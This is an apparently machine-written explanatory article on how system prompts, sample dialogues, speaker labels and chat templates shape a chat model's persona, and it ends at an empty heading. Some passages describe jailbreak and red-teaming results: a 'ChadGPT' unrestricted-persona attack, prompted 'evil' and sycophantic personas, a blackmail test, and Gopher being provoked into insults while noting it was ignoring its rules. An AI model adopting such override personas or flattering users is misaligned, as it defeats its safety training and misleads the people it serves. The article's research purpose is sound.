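# How hidden prompts and sample dialogues shape the persona of a chat model

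## What the model reads before the user's first message

A chat model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that can hold a written conversation in ordinary language over many turns. At its core is a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a given text continues.

The company running a chat service usually places text before the user's first message, and the model receives both. The user does not see this added text, which may describe a character with a name and a manner, give examples of how that character talks, and mark where one speaker stops and the next begins. It helps determine the model's *persona*, the character whose traits, manner and claims about itself the replies show.

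### How a text predictor comes to answer questions

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where wₙ₊₁ is the next token and w₁ … wₙ is the *context*. The context is all the text the model reads when it produces the next token, including any the user can't see.

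To get a whole passage out of such a model, software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. The probability of a complete reply r₁ … rₘ is therefore a product:

P(r₁ … rₘ | context) = P(r₁ | context) × P(r₂ | context, r₁) × … × P(rₘ | context, r₁ … rₘ₋₁)

The probability of each word the model generates depends on the context, so a sentence at the top of a conversation can still affect the hundredth word of an answer, even though the model's weights have not changed.

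A *base model* is a language model that has had only this training in prediction, before any training as an assistant. Predicting text well requires many other abilities. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that a model needs some grasp of long multiplication to correctly continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. Their other example is a story completed by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. Continuing the story requires some representation of what each of them wants and knows.

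A base model has no character of its own. It continues whatever text it gets, in the manner of whoever seems to be writing. *The many masks LLMs wear*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes a small trial of this. Its writer gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 143 words of a new piece by a colleague, and the model identified the colleague as the author, though it imitated his style poorly when it continued the piece. The same habit makes base models awkward to use. When asked for the capital of France, one may continue by asking for the capital of Germany, then Italy, since lists of quiz questions are common on the web. The article describes fixing this by putting the label "User" before the question and "Assistant" after it. The text then looks like a transcript, so the most likely continuation is an answer, and the model gives the right one. It then goes on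 to write the user's next question as well, which the surrounding software has to deal with.

Labels work because of *in-context learning*, in which text in the context changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). In the standard demonstration, the context contains a few English words, each followed by its French translation, then one English word alone, and the model will often supply the French. Shanahan and colleagues call this the ability to "carry on in the same vein" and base much of their account of chat models on it. A transcript in which one speaker is always brief and courteous is also a pattern, and a model can continue it in the same way.

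### The parts of a dialogue prompt

Shanahan and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, describe two steps that turn a base model into what they call a dialogue agent. The developer embeds the model in a turn-taking system, which alternates the model's text with the user's, and supplies a *dialogue prompt* to start the exchange. The prompt opens with a *preamble*, which announces a dialogue, like the opening of a play script, and briefly describes the part the agent will play. It then gives *sample dialogue*, invented exchanges in which each speech begins with the character's name and a colon. The prompt ends with a cue for the user, a label with nothing after it. All of this text comes before the real conversation and is hidden from the user.

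Suppose a botanical garden wants a guide called Wren on its website and has only a base model to build it with. The first ten rows of the table are an invented prompt for Wren, and the rest show what happens when a visitor writes in.

| Line | Text in the context | What it is | On the visitor's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The following is a conversation between a visitor to Holm Garden and Wren, the garden's AI guide. | Preamble | Nothing |
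| 2 | Wren knows trees well, keeps answers short and has a dry sense of humour. | Preamble | Nothing |
| 3 | When Wren does not know something, Wren says so. | Preamble | Nothing |
| 4 | Visitor: Which is the oldest tree here? | Sample dialogue | Nothing |
| 5 | Wren: The yew by the north gate, at about 600 years. It has seen off a lot of gardeners. | Sample dialogue | Nothing |
| 6 | Visitor: Can I eat the red berries on it? | Sample dialogue | Nothing |
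| 7 | Wren: Please don't. The seeds are poisonous, and the café has scones. | Sample dialogue | Nothing |
| 8 | Visitor: When will the magnolias flower? | Sample dialogue | Nothing |
| 9 | Wren: I don't know yet. Late March in most years, if the frost allows. | Sample dialogue | Nothing |
| 10 | Visitor: | Cue for the user | An empty text box |
| 10, continued | Is there anywhere to sit out of the rain? | The visitor's message | The same words |
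| 11 | Wren: | Cue for the character, which the software adds | Nothing |
| 11, continued | The palm house, just past the pond. It is warm in there, and the benches are dry. | The model's reply | The same words |

The visitor has typed nine words. The model, at the moment it begins to answer, has 118 in front of it.

On the first turn of the loop, the software joins the visitor's message to the ten hidden lines, adds Wren's name and a colon, and sends the whole text to the model. The model produces the reply one token at a time. A reply about the palm house is a likely continuation because it fits the description in lines 1 to 3 and sounds like the speaker of lines 5, 7 and 9. But Holm Garden may not have a palm house. The prompt does not mention one, and a base model may well add one simply because botanical gardens tend to have them.

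The model can keep writing after Wren's answer ends. Because the text so far alternates between two speakers, the model will most likely continue with a new line bearing the visitor's label and an invented question about benches. The software checks for that label, stops the model when it appears, and discards the extra text. It then removes the remaining cues and shows the visitor the reply.

The reply also stays in the transcript. When the visitor writes again, the software adds the new message and sends the whole transcript again, starting from line 1. The model keeps no record between turns, so its apparent memory of the conversation comes entirely from rereading. Wren's speech in line 9, which the garden's web developer made up, therefore appears in the same text and under the same label as Wren's speech in line 11, which the model generated.

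Even a small detail like the closing cue can matter a good deal in practice. *A Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT)–Powered Chatbot as a Simulated Patient* describes a chatbot on which people practise taking a medical history. Its developers found that the model kept slipping out of the patient's role, especially when the talk turned to possibly serious illness. Adding detail about the role and repeating that the goal was to impersonate a patient helped little. The most useful change was to put the patient's name and a colon after everything the user typed, so that the most likely continuation was something the patient would say. The developers judged this informally, from interviews they ran themselves while improving the prompt, and they do not report the size of the effect.

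The text a model rereads grows with every turn, and a model can accept only a limited amount. Microsoft ran into this limit with a character it built for the game Minecraft using a language model called Codex. Each request contained a fixed opening prompt, the player's earlier inputs and the model's earlier completions. When the total passed 2,048 tokens, the software notified the player and went back to the opening prompt, which kept the character but dropped the conversation. Today's models accept far longer contexts, but they still have a limit.

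### The same parts in current products

Wren runs on a base model, and *Role-Play with Large Language Models* is mainly about base models too. Companies seldom offer these to the public as chat services. Shanahan and colleagues note that an agent made of a base model and a prompt is liable to produce toxic or unsafe text. Developers reduce that risk by training the base model further on dialogues and feedback, which produces a *tuned model* that answers as an assistant by default. It doesn't need a sample dialogue to treat a question as something to answer.

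Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who run chat models, stresses that a model predicts text by continuing a sequence of tokens, whether or not it has had chat training. The developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role (usually system, user or assistant), and a *chat template* turns the list into one continuous text with special markers between the messages. In the guide's example, the system message is a single sentence asking for a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model, Zephyr-7B, begins its answer with "Matey", says that humans cannot eat helicopters, and suggests "a hearty plate o' grog" instead.

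That sentence about the pirate is a *system prompt*, the developer's instructions in the slot that the template reserves for them. It serves the same purpose as Wren's preamble, and the template's markers replace the names and colons. The reply no longer has to be cut off at the next label, because a tuned model learns to end its own turn. OpenAI (2024) specifies, in a document on how its models should behave, that the application always sets the role of a message, while the model generates the content and the signal that the turn is over.

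Sample dialogue has become optional, but it is still in use. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* still strongly advises developers to include examples, and recommends a small, varied set over a long list of special cases. Developers can also put examples in the conversation itself. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, which documents the interface other companies' software uses to reach Claude, says that developers may write the earlier assistant messages in a request themselves instead of using Claude's actual replies.

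The loop has barely changed. By default, software using that interface sends the full conversation history with each request, as the garden's website does. Anthropic is testing an alternative in which its servers store the conversation and the developer sends only the new messages. Several recent Claude models also accept another hidden system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the one at the start. In systems that use tools, tool descriptions and material from outside sources also take up room in the context.

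Ordinary users chat with products whose hidden text they did not write. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that Claude's website and apps use a system prompt at the start of every conversation. It gives the model recent information, such as details of Anthropic's current products, and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, so users cannot assume that the published text opened their own conversation. According to Understanding AI, ChatGPT's system prompt at first began by describing "Assistant" as a large language model trained by OpenAI. In January 2023, OpenAI changed the opening to address the model as ChatGPT, which gave the character the product's name.

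*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) gives a role-play account of base models and says it is unclear how further training affects that account. Marks and colleagues, writing about tuned models three years later, argue that it broadly holds. In their view, further training refines one particular character, and the model continues to produce what that character would say. They are unsure how complete an explanation this is.

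### Persona as a pattern in behaviour

Wren's persona consists of traits that can be observed in its replies: Wren is brief and dry, admits when it doesn't know something, and describes itself as the garden's guide. If a different preamble made the same model long-winded and solemn, the persona would have changed, whether or not anything inside the model had.

The character's claims about itself are also part of the pattern, and they need not be true of the machine. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending-machine business that promised a customer to bring the goods itself, and described the blue blazer and red tie it had on. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter companion to their paper, compares a persona to Hamlet, whose psychology people can discuss sensibly without believing he exists.

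Researchers disagree about what underlies this pattern. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* takes no position on whether a model contains explicit representations of its characters, but argues that a base model has no agenda or true voice of its own underneath them. Marks and colleagues leave more open for tuned models and describe two opposing views. In one, the model has goals of its own and wears the Assistant, its default character, as a mask. In the other, it resembles a simulation engine that only works out what the character would probably do. Defining persona by behaviour doesn't require accepting either view, and the model's replies are what experiments on hidden prompts can measure most directly.

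## How speaker labels and chat templates tell the model whose turn it is

In Wren's transcript, the garden's software adds "Wren:" after the visitor's question. This label is a *turn cue*, which ends one speaker's text and names the next speaker. The model has no separate setting for whose part it plays, so the cue has to indicate this. If the software added "Visitor:" instead, the same model would most likely write another question about the garden. The same weights produce both distributions, P(next token | transcript, "Wren:") and P(next token | transcript, "Visitor:").

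Researchers sometimes have a model play both sides of a conversation on purpose. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) had two copies of one model talk to each other to produce conversations in which they could test how steadily a model expresses a character's values. They told one copy that it was, for instance, Gandalf, and the other that it was "simulating a human using a chatbot" and had to keep each reply to one sentence. These full instructions assigned the roles, whereas Wren's software relies on a label.

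### Labels in plain text

Developers first marked turns with ordinary words. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) introduced Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters. When they gave it only the question "What am I thinking?", it did not answer. One attempt produced a first-person story about lying awake at 12:37 on a Friday night, another something like a blog post about the Golden Globes, and a third a string of further questions.

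To make Gopher converse, its developers put a hidden prompt of roughly 800 tokens at the start and gave every message the same format. The software added "User:" and the person's message to the history, then a blank line and "Gopher:", and let the model continue. Like Wren's software, it cut the text off when the model began the user's next line, here a blank line followed by "User:". It also cut off replies that reached a maximum length.

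A base model can follow this format because the web is full of transcripts. Rae and colleagues collected dialogue from their own training text by searching for runs of at least six paragraphs that alternated between two opening prefixes, such as "Q." or a name followed by a colon. They report that this reliably found good dialogue.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used a similar device for Anthropic's assistant in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They placed fourteen invented conversations before the real one, and their software ended each reply when the model produced the string "Human:". Paid workers then chatted with pairs of models and chose the better replies. The researchers left models with no prompt out of this comparison, explaining that these would be very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or produce the stop string. But they included models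 prompted with a single example conversation, so one example was apparently enough to establish the turns.

Plain labels consist of ordinary letters, so they can also appear within a reply. If someone asks Wren for a short play set in the garden, the script may well contain a line that begins with "Visitor:", and the software will cut the play off there.

### A chat template, marker by marker

Chat templates replace these labels with special tokens, entries in the model's vocabulary that developers reserve for structure. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the template for Llama 3. Suppose the garden moves Wren to the tuned version of Llama 3 and drops the sample dialogue. When the visitor asks about shelter from the rain, the text would contain these pieces, in this order.

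| Piece of text | Its job | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| A start-of-text marker | Opens the context | The software |
| The word "system" between two header markers | Opens the slot for the developer's instructions | The software |
| The description of Wren | Serves as the system prompt | The developer |
| An end-of-turn marker | Closes the instructions | The software |
| The word "user" between two header markers | Opens the visitor's slot | The software |
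| The question about the rain | Asks for something | The visitor |
| An end-of-turn marker | Closes the question | The software |
| The word "assistant" between two header markers | Cues the reply | The software |
| The answer | Replies to the visitor | The model |
| An end-of-turn marker | Signals that the reply is complete | The model |

The prompt always ends with the last user message and the assistant header, and the line breaks are part of the format. The end-of-turn marker in the last row shows where the model's reply ends, as the string "User:" did for Gopher. Because the marker is a separate token, the model can write a play with a character called Visitor without the reply being cut off at that character's name.

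Tools complicate turn-taking. Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation includes a fourth role, "ipython", for the output of programs. The model stops with an end-of-message marker when it needs a program's result before continuing, and with an end-of-turn marker when it has finished responding to the user.

In OpenAI's Harmony format, which its open gpt-oss models use, the model writes some of the cues itself. The format has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. In OpenAI's basic example, the user asks for the sum of 2 and 2, and the software ends the prompt with a start marker and the word "assistant". The model then completes the header by naming a *channel*, a label for the message's purpose. It writes "analysis", works out what to do, and closes the message. It then opens a second assistant message in the "final" channel, gives the answer, and produces a marker that signals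 the software to stop. To use a tool, the model addresses a message to a named function, and the output comes back under the function's name.

Harmony also splits the persona description between two messages. The system message opens with the sentence "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI", which OpenAI tells developers never to change. A developer who wants a different identity describes it in the developer message that follows. The prompt for a gpt-oss version of Wren would therefore identify the model first as ChatGPT and then as Wren, and its replies would appear under the heading "assistant".

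### Why a tuned model depends on its template

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these training methods, explains that every training stage after the base model relies on the chat template. Each reply the model learns from comes after the same assistant header. Training therefore makes the Assistant's manner more likely in contexts that end with that header, but gives the model much less guidance about what to write in other contexts.

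Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* says that developers have to reproduce Llama 3's prompt format exactly for effective use, and OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without the Harmony format, though neither gives measurements.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) measured how the chat template affects the variety of a model's answers. They gave five small tuned models the same tasks with the full template and as bare instructions. For questions and story openings, they generated ten responses to each prompt, turned each response into a vector e that represents its meaning, and scored variety as the average distance 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs. On one set of story openings, Llama 3 8B scored 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. The bare instruction gave more variety in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The researchers also asked for a random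 news item 1,024 times. With the template, the headlines were overwhelmingly about science, while the bare request also produced many about sport, health and politics.

Two intermediate formats help show which part of the template matters. When Yun and colleagues kept the layout but replaced the special tokens with meaningless strings, variety rose only modestly. When they removed the special tokens and left the plain words "user" and "assistant", variety rose more, but was still much lower than with the bare instruction. The tuned habits thus seem to depend on the general look of a dialogue as well as on the exact tokens. A slightly wrong template need not break a model outright, and Meta says that prompts in the Llama 3 format should work unchanged in Llama 3.1.

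In a separate test, researchers trained one model in several formats. Keeping the same format after training mattered for school mathematics and following detailed instructions, but made little difference on knowledge questions.

*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports a similar loss of variety across fourteen models. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote about a river or a weaver, but without their chat templates they also used a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

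Variety is only loosely related to persona. One would expect a single settled character to give similar answers, but these experiments did not measure how polite or cautious the replies were, or whether the speaker still called itself an AI.

### The label as evidence about the speaker

A label also gives the model information about the speaker. If the garden's prompt used "Dr Wren:", a base model would probably produce more Latin names, since people with that title tend to use them in the text it learned from. With "Wren (CHATBOT):", the model would be more likely to mention being a computer program and less likely to claim to have planted the magnolias. The preamble describes Wren once, but the label appears before each of Wren's turns, including the one the model is about to write.

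In a tuned model, the everyday meaning of the label probably matters less. Google's Gemma 3 uses "model" where Llama uses "assistant", and it still answers as an assistant by default. A model can also adopt a different persona under the usual label. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (Pape, Mavali and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 talks like a pirate, much as Zephyr-7B did, right after the ordinary assistant header.

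Some users change the header. One template for the tuned Llama 3 70B, hosted on Hugging Face, replaces "assistant" with a character's name. This gives the model a clue about the character right before it speaks, but it also removes the word that training tied to the Assistant. It is hard to say which effect is larger, because no experiments appear to have renamed the assistant role and then scored the persona of the replies. The evidence has to come from studies of other questions.

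The closest test looks at how models treat mistakes. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own earlier reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In the other conditions, they also added an exact copy of the statement under a different role: a user message, a tool's output, or a stored memory in the system message. They ran 30 problems in each of twelve combinations of model and subject, using nine models.

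Repeating the mistake outside the model's own reasoning made models much more likely to point it out. Llama 3.3 70B never flagged an arithmetic mistake that appeared only in its own reasoning, but it did so in 60% of cases when a user message repeated the mistake and in 87% when the memory repeated it. Repeating it in a tool message made almost no difference. The effect was statistically significant in ten of the twelve combinations, with gains of 23 to 93 percentage points. The other two involved models that already flagged most of the errors.

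Some of that gain is unrelated to roles, because the comparison condition had no second copy of the mistake, and a copy set apart from the surrounding text is easier to single out. Chen and colleagues tested this in one model by setting the copy off with brackets or tags that named no role, and found that the boundary and the role label each contributed. They counted only explicit corrections, although models often reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake. The results show that a tuned model handles the same sentence differently when the label assigns it to someone else, but not whether a new label would also make the speaker warmer or more formal.

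In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study a small Gemma 3 model at the point where the turn passes from the user to the model. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into separate features that often have a recognisable meaning. The model answered as the default Assistant, as one of four personas (a janitor in a CD shop, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy), or by writing a story. The researchers examined the five tokens between the user's message and the reply, along with pronouns, and kept features that differed between these settings and had a consistent effect on the output.

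At the last token before the reply, a line break, the researchers found 18 such features in an early layer and 83 and 90 in two later ones. So by the end of the turn cue, the model's activity already reflects a good deal about the kind of speaker to come. But the study can't isolate the label's effect, because all the settings used the same label and the researchers discarded features that were about equally active in all of them.

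They also strengthened and weakened individual features. Four features in the early layer could bring the Assistant back during a role-play, so that it talked about how to play the character instead of playing it. Three of them did this even when the persona had already replied. The intervention worked only if it covered at least part of a later user message, which suggests that the model partly determines which persona will answer while it is still processing the question.

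### When the format breaks

Base models also run on past the answer outside dialogue. In an example from Meta's Llama 4 documentation, the prompt gives the French for apple and banana and leaves the entry for cherry unfinished. The base model fills in "cerise", then adds dates, elderberries, figs and eight other fruits before the printed output breaks off. Even a tuned model can go on to write the user's next line if the software ignores its end-of-turn marker, because the model can compute a next token for any text.

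Old templates also cause trouble. According to Meta, Llama 2 put user messages between a pair of instruction tags. Llama 3 replaced the tags with headers, and Llama 4 changed the header markers. A developer who updates the model but keeps the old template sends it strings that had no special role in its training. The experiments on variety support a milder effect than the return to the base model that people sometimes describe. Without any template, tuned models asked for a metaphor about time still produced metaphors about time, but a wider range of them.

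In Harmony, the marker that ends a final answer is only a signal to the software, which must replace it with the ordinary end-of-message marker before storing the reply. The software should usually delete the earlier reasoning too, unless the model called a tool partway through. OpenAI warns that the reasoning in the analysis channel does not meet the same safety standards as the final answer, and tells developers not to show it to users.

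Software can also label text with the wrong role. If the garden's website stored one of Wren's answers as a visitor's message, the next request would attribute that answer to the visitor. If the answer contained a wrong flowering date, the model might well correct it without indicating that the mistake was Wren's.

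## What a written description in the preamble does

The label "Wren:" shows the model whose turn it is but says little about Wren's character. Most of that comes from the preamble, which describes Wren's job, knowledge of trees, sense of humour and habit of admitting ignorance. Other developers' prompts contain much the same elements. In *On the Effectiveness of Creating Conversational Agent Personalities Through Prompting*, Gu, Degachi and colleagues (2023) built a chatbot that raised money for an invented wildlife charity. Their prompt had four parts: a task (act as a fundraiser), a goal (get the other person to donate), some rules (keep replies short, give no web addresses) and a persona (a name and a few traits).

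The garden could write a fuller description of Wren along the same lines.

| Content | Example | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The guide is called Wren. | How the character refers to itself |
| Role | Wren is the garden's AI guide. | Which questions and tasks belong to the character |
| Traits | Wren is patient and curious. | How the character reacts, whatever the subject |
| Tone | Wren gives short answers with dry humour. | Wording and length |
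| Rules | Wren never recommends eating a plant. | What the character does in a particular situation |
| Date | Today is 14 March. | The meaning of "next week" or "this spring" |
| Knowledge | The palm house is closed until May. | Facts that the model could not have learned in training |

A model can make up a personality from one adjective, but it can't work out today's date or whether the palm house is open. The developer has to put these facts in the context or give the model a tool that looks them up. When the context didn't mention the palm house, Wren guessed that it was open and sent a visitor there.

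Describing a character as helpful or honest also doesn't supply missing facts. Rae and colleagues print a conversation in which Gopher, with its hidden prompt in place, names the wrong winner of the 2021 women's US Open and gives the value of e^(iπ) + 1 as 2 instead of 0. When the user asks whether it is uncertain about any of its answers, it says no. Wren's rule about admitting ignorance has the same weakness, because the model can follow it only when it can detect that it lacks the answer.

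### Traits the developer never wrote down

Even the fuller description leaves most of Wren's character open. A visitor may ask what Wren thinks of pesticides, swear at it, or be seven years old, and the preamble covers none of this. The model's reply usually suits the character anyway, because certain traits occur together in the text it learned from. People who know a lot about trees and work in a public garden probably also dislike litter and have some practice with children. The description makes the model more likely to reply as that kind of person would, including in ways the description doesn't mention.

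In one version of Gu and colleagues' fundraiser, for example, GPT-3.5 claimed to have found its purpose in helping organisations like the charity, although the four-part template does not include a life story.

A role can also bring values with it. In *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026) wrote system prompts that gave almost no information about a role except its name, such as "mother" or "principal". In one example, a user asked how to discredit legitimate voices of dissent. A model given a list of ethical principles answered with methods, including misinformation and censorship. With the role prompt, the model refused and mentioned the respect, fairness and integrity it upheld as a mother, although the prompt hadn't listed those values.

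Zhou and colleagues express the idea as an equation:

P(y | x, r) = P(y | x, vᵣ, cᵣ)

Here x is the user's request, y is the reply and r is the role. The role brings a set of values, vᵣ, and a way of interpreting situations, cᵣ. The researchers also offer a proof that a role does better than a fixed list of principles. But the proof depends mostly on the assumption that the role is ideal, meaning that it brings exactly the right values and the right understanding of each case.

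The experiments by Zhou and colleagues are more informative, with some reservations. On a set of requests designed to get around a model's safety training, their method cut unsafe outputs from DeepSeek-V3 from 81.4% to 3.6%. The description doesn't account for all of this drop, because the method also uses role-prompted critics that review each answer and send it back for revision. In a separate test of whether a model would resort to blackmail, the role alone reduced the rate from 65% to 8% in one case. The researchers chose their roles by trying many candidates on a benchmark and keeping those that did well. "Mother", for instance, worked better than "parent". A developer's first idea for a role would probably have less effect than these carefully selected ones.

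### Gopher's instruction to be polite

An early test of a described character used Gopher, whose hidden prompt included an instruction to be "respectful, polite, and inclusive". Rae and colleagues tested whether this instruction changed how toxic the model's replies were, and whether the effect depended on model size. They compared a family of similar models, from one with 44 million parameters up to Gopher itself.

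Without the dialogue prompt, the researchers gave the models about 10,000 sentence-length pieces of web text, some of them offensive, and generated 25 continuations of each. An automatic classifier, Perspective API, scored the toxicity of every continuation. Toxic openings led to toxic continuations, and this tendency grew with model size before levelling off at around 7 billion parameters. When the models wrote with no opening text, toxicity was low and did not rise with size. This suggests that the larger models were better at continuing in the manner of the text they were given, as one would expect of better text predictors, and not more toxic in general.

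With the dialogue prompt, the trend disappeared. From 117 million parameters upwards, toxicity tended to fall slightly as model size increased, except in response to the most toxic inputs. Rae and colleagues suggest that larger models may take better account of the prompt. If so, large models matched the prompt's polite description using the same ability that led them to match offensive openings.

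The experiment can't show that the description was responsible, though that is a plausible reading. The prompt also contained an invented conversation in which Gopher expressed dislike of a user's offensive language, and that example alone could have made the model's replies more polite. Askell and colleagues also found that toxicity stopped rising with model size when they used a prompt made up largely of sample conversations. Gopher's two tests also used different inputs. The unprompted models continued sentences from the web, while the prompted models answered questions adapted from the same collection. Answering a rude question may lead to less toxicity than finishing a rude sentence.

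The politeness was also fragile. In related work, researchers used Gopher to write questions that would provoke bad behaviour from the prompted version, which responded with insults and discriminatory jokes. It had evidently processed the rule against discussing political, social and religious issues, because it occasionally opened a reply with a note in square brackets saying that it was ignoring that request, and then discussed them.

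### How researchers score a prompted trait

It is easier to test a description by itself on tuned models, since they can hold a conversation without sample dialogue. In 2023, Gu and colleagues wrote eight fundraiser personas, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and analytical or emotional. They put each persona through ten scripted conversations on GPT-3.5 and again on GPT-4, then counted words in nineteen categories that psychologists associate with such traits. Word use differed reliably according to the prompted traits in twelve categories with GPT-4 and in four with GPT-3.5.

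Some of the differences were in the wrong direction. GPT-4 scored higher on a measure of social status when the prompt called it authoritative, as expected, but it used slightly fewer words expressing certainty. Word counts are crude, because one word may belong to several categories.

Researchers now more often use other language models as judges. *DIAL* (2026), a paper about controlling how strongly a model follows an instruction, tests descriptions of seven personas in this way. For each persona, the model answered 20 questions ten times each. Three judge models then gave every answer two marks from 0 to 100, one for how clearly it expressed the persona and one for coherence. Each judge's mark is an average over the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge assigns to each:

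mark = Σₖ k × P(judge gives score k)

A judge that is split evenly between 80 and 90 therefore gives a mark of 85. The researchers took the median of the three marks so that one outlying mark could not decide the result. The table shows the averages for Qwen2.5-7B, a small tuned model, with no description, with the description in the system prompt, and with the same description before the question in the user's message.

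| Persona | No description | System prompt | User's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.0 | 92.5 | 90.9 |
| Sycophantic | 13.9 | 70.3 | 70.8 |
| Hallucinating | 13.2 | 76.1 | 79.3 |
| Apathetic | 4.4 | 54.8 | 69.6 |
| Humorous | 0.1 | 90.8 | 92.8 |
| Impolite | 0.0 | 22.5 | 39.0 |
| Optimistic | 74.6 | 94.1 | 96.0 |
| Mean of the seven | 15.2 | 71.6 | 76.9 |
| Coherence | 97.5 | 90.5 | 89.2 |

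A system prompt alone moved Qwen from no visible malice to a malice score of 92.5. The score means that the judges found the trait very plain in a typical answer, not that 92.5% of the answers were evil. Sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with the user, rose from 13.9 to 70.3. Coherence fell by about seven points.

The first column describes Qwen's version of the Assistant, which is already cheerful, so prompting it with a description of an optimist changes little. Rudeness was much harder to prompt than evil, which is odd if training is a general barrier against bad behaviour. Perhaps this is because the Assistant is courteous by habit in every sentence it writes, and it can play a villain without breaking that habit, but the scores aren't enough to tell.

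Other models respond differently to the same descriptions. Phi-4-14B refused the evil persona, scoring 0.0, but took on the humorous one, scoring 96.1. The researchers also tested removing the description from the prompt and applying it through an adapter, a small add-on network that edits the model's internal activity. At the adapter's strongest tested setting, Phi's evil score rose to 24.4, but it stayed below 1 when the description was also in the prompt. Reading the description seems to have helped trigger the refusal.

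Such scores depend on the judge. Phi-4-14B was itself one of the three judges, along with two larger models. In another of *DIAL*'s tests, a different judge gave lower scores but ranked the methods in the same order, so comparisons within one table are more trustworthy than any single score.

### Roles, accuracy and refusals

Many developers open a prompt by telling the model that it is an expert. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether this improves the model's performance. Zheng and colleagues, in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2024), found no reliable benefit across 162 roles. Hu, Rostami and Thomason, in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), cite work on both sides and argue that the studies disagree because they used different kinds of task.

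One study tested six models with twelve descriptions, eight of experts and four of general manners, such as that of a critic or a safety monitor, each in three lengths. The expert descriptions made recall of knowledge somewhat worse. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no description to 68.0% with the shortest expert description and 66.3% with the longest.

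A judge model marked written answers out of ten. Expert descriptions raised the marks by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science and engineering questions, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding and slightly for humanities and mathematics. In one example, a user asked for the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice. With no description, the model correctly answered 35/36. When described as a mathematics expert, it miscounted the outcomes and lost nearly all its marks.

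An expert description mostly makes the model write like an expert. When asked to draft an email requesting a supervisor's feedback on a report, the model with the expert description added a subject line, a courteous opening and a numbered list of points, and its score rose from 7 to 9. Hu and colleagues say that the science persona adds no knowledge and leads the model towards a structure that the judge expects. They suspect that the extra instructions interfere with recall, but offer this only as a possible explanation.

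Descriptions had a larger effect on refusals. On JailbreakBench, a collection of attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, a "Safety Monitor" description raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%. A shorter version raised it about half as much. One of the attacks supplies its own persona by telling the model to play "ChadGPT", a character free of all restrictions. Qwen2.5-7B played the character when it had no other description, but refused when it had the Safety Monitor description. A higher refusal rate under attack is welcome, but it doesn't show whether the model also started refusing harmless requests.

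Two of the six models had learned to reason at length by imitating solutions from another model, DeepSeek's R1. Every description improved their scores in reasoning, coding and science, and an unrelated persona helped about as much as a matching one. Hu and colleagues think that any long structured text triggered the models' reasoning habits. The same two models refused none of the attacks under any description, because their later training contained no examples of refusal and had apparently erased what they learned from earlier ones. The researchers conclude that a description can only amplify what training has left in the model. Two models are limited evidence for such a general rule, but it is a useful warning for the garden, since writing "Wren is careful" will do little if the model has no careful habits to draw on.

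### The same description in the system slot and the user's message

In *DIAL*'s tests, a description often worked better in the user's message than in the system prompt. Qwen's mean persona score was 71.6 with the description in the system prompt and 76.9 with it in the user's message. For LFM2.5-1.2B, a still smaller model, the scores were 76.5 and 88.9. Phi-4-14B did better with the description in the system prompt, scoring 68.5 compared with 64.9.

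Distance is unlikely to explain the gap, because each test was a single question and only a few markers separated it from the description even in the system slot. The role label itself may matter, since a tuned model has been trained extensively to do what the user's message asks. In the smallest model, the stronger persona also came with lower coherence, which fell from 77.1 to 68.4 when the description moved into the user's message.

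Hu and colleagues found that the effect of putting an expert description in the system prompt rather than the user's message depends on how the model was trained. In models trained to attend closely to system prompts, such as Llama, the descriptions helped more and hurt less in the system prompt. In Qwen and a model from Mistral, placement made little difference. Gemma 2 has no system role, and Ministral-8B's template puts the system prompt at the start of the user's message, so Ministral-8B receives the same text either way.

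None of these tests measured authority, which is the main practical reason for having a system slot. They used a cooperative user who asked one question. A company also has to consider visitors who write that Wren is now a pirate. If Wren's description were in the user's message, it would have the same label as the visitor's instruction and would compete with it.

### Where descriptions fail

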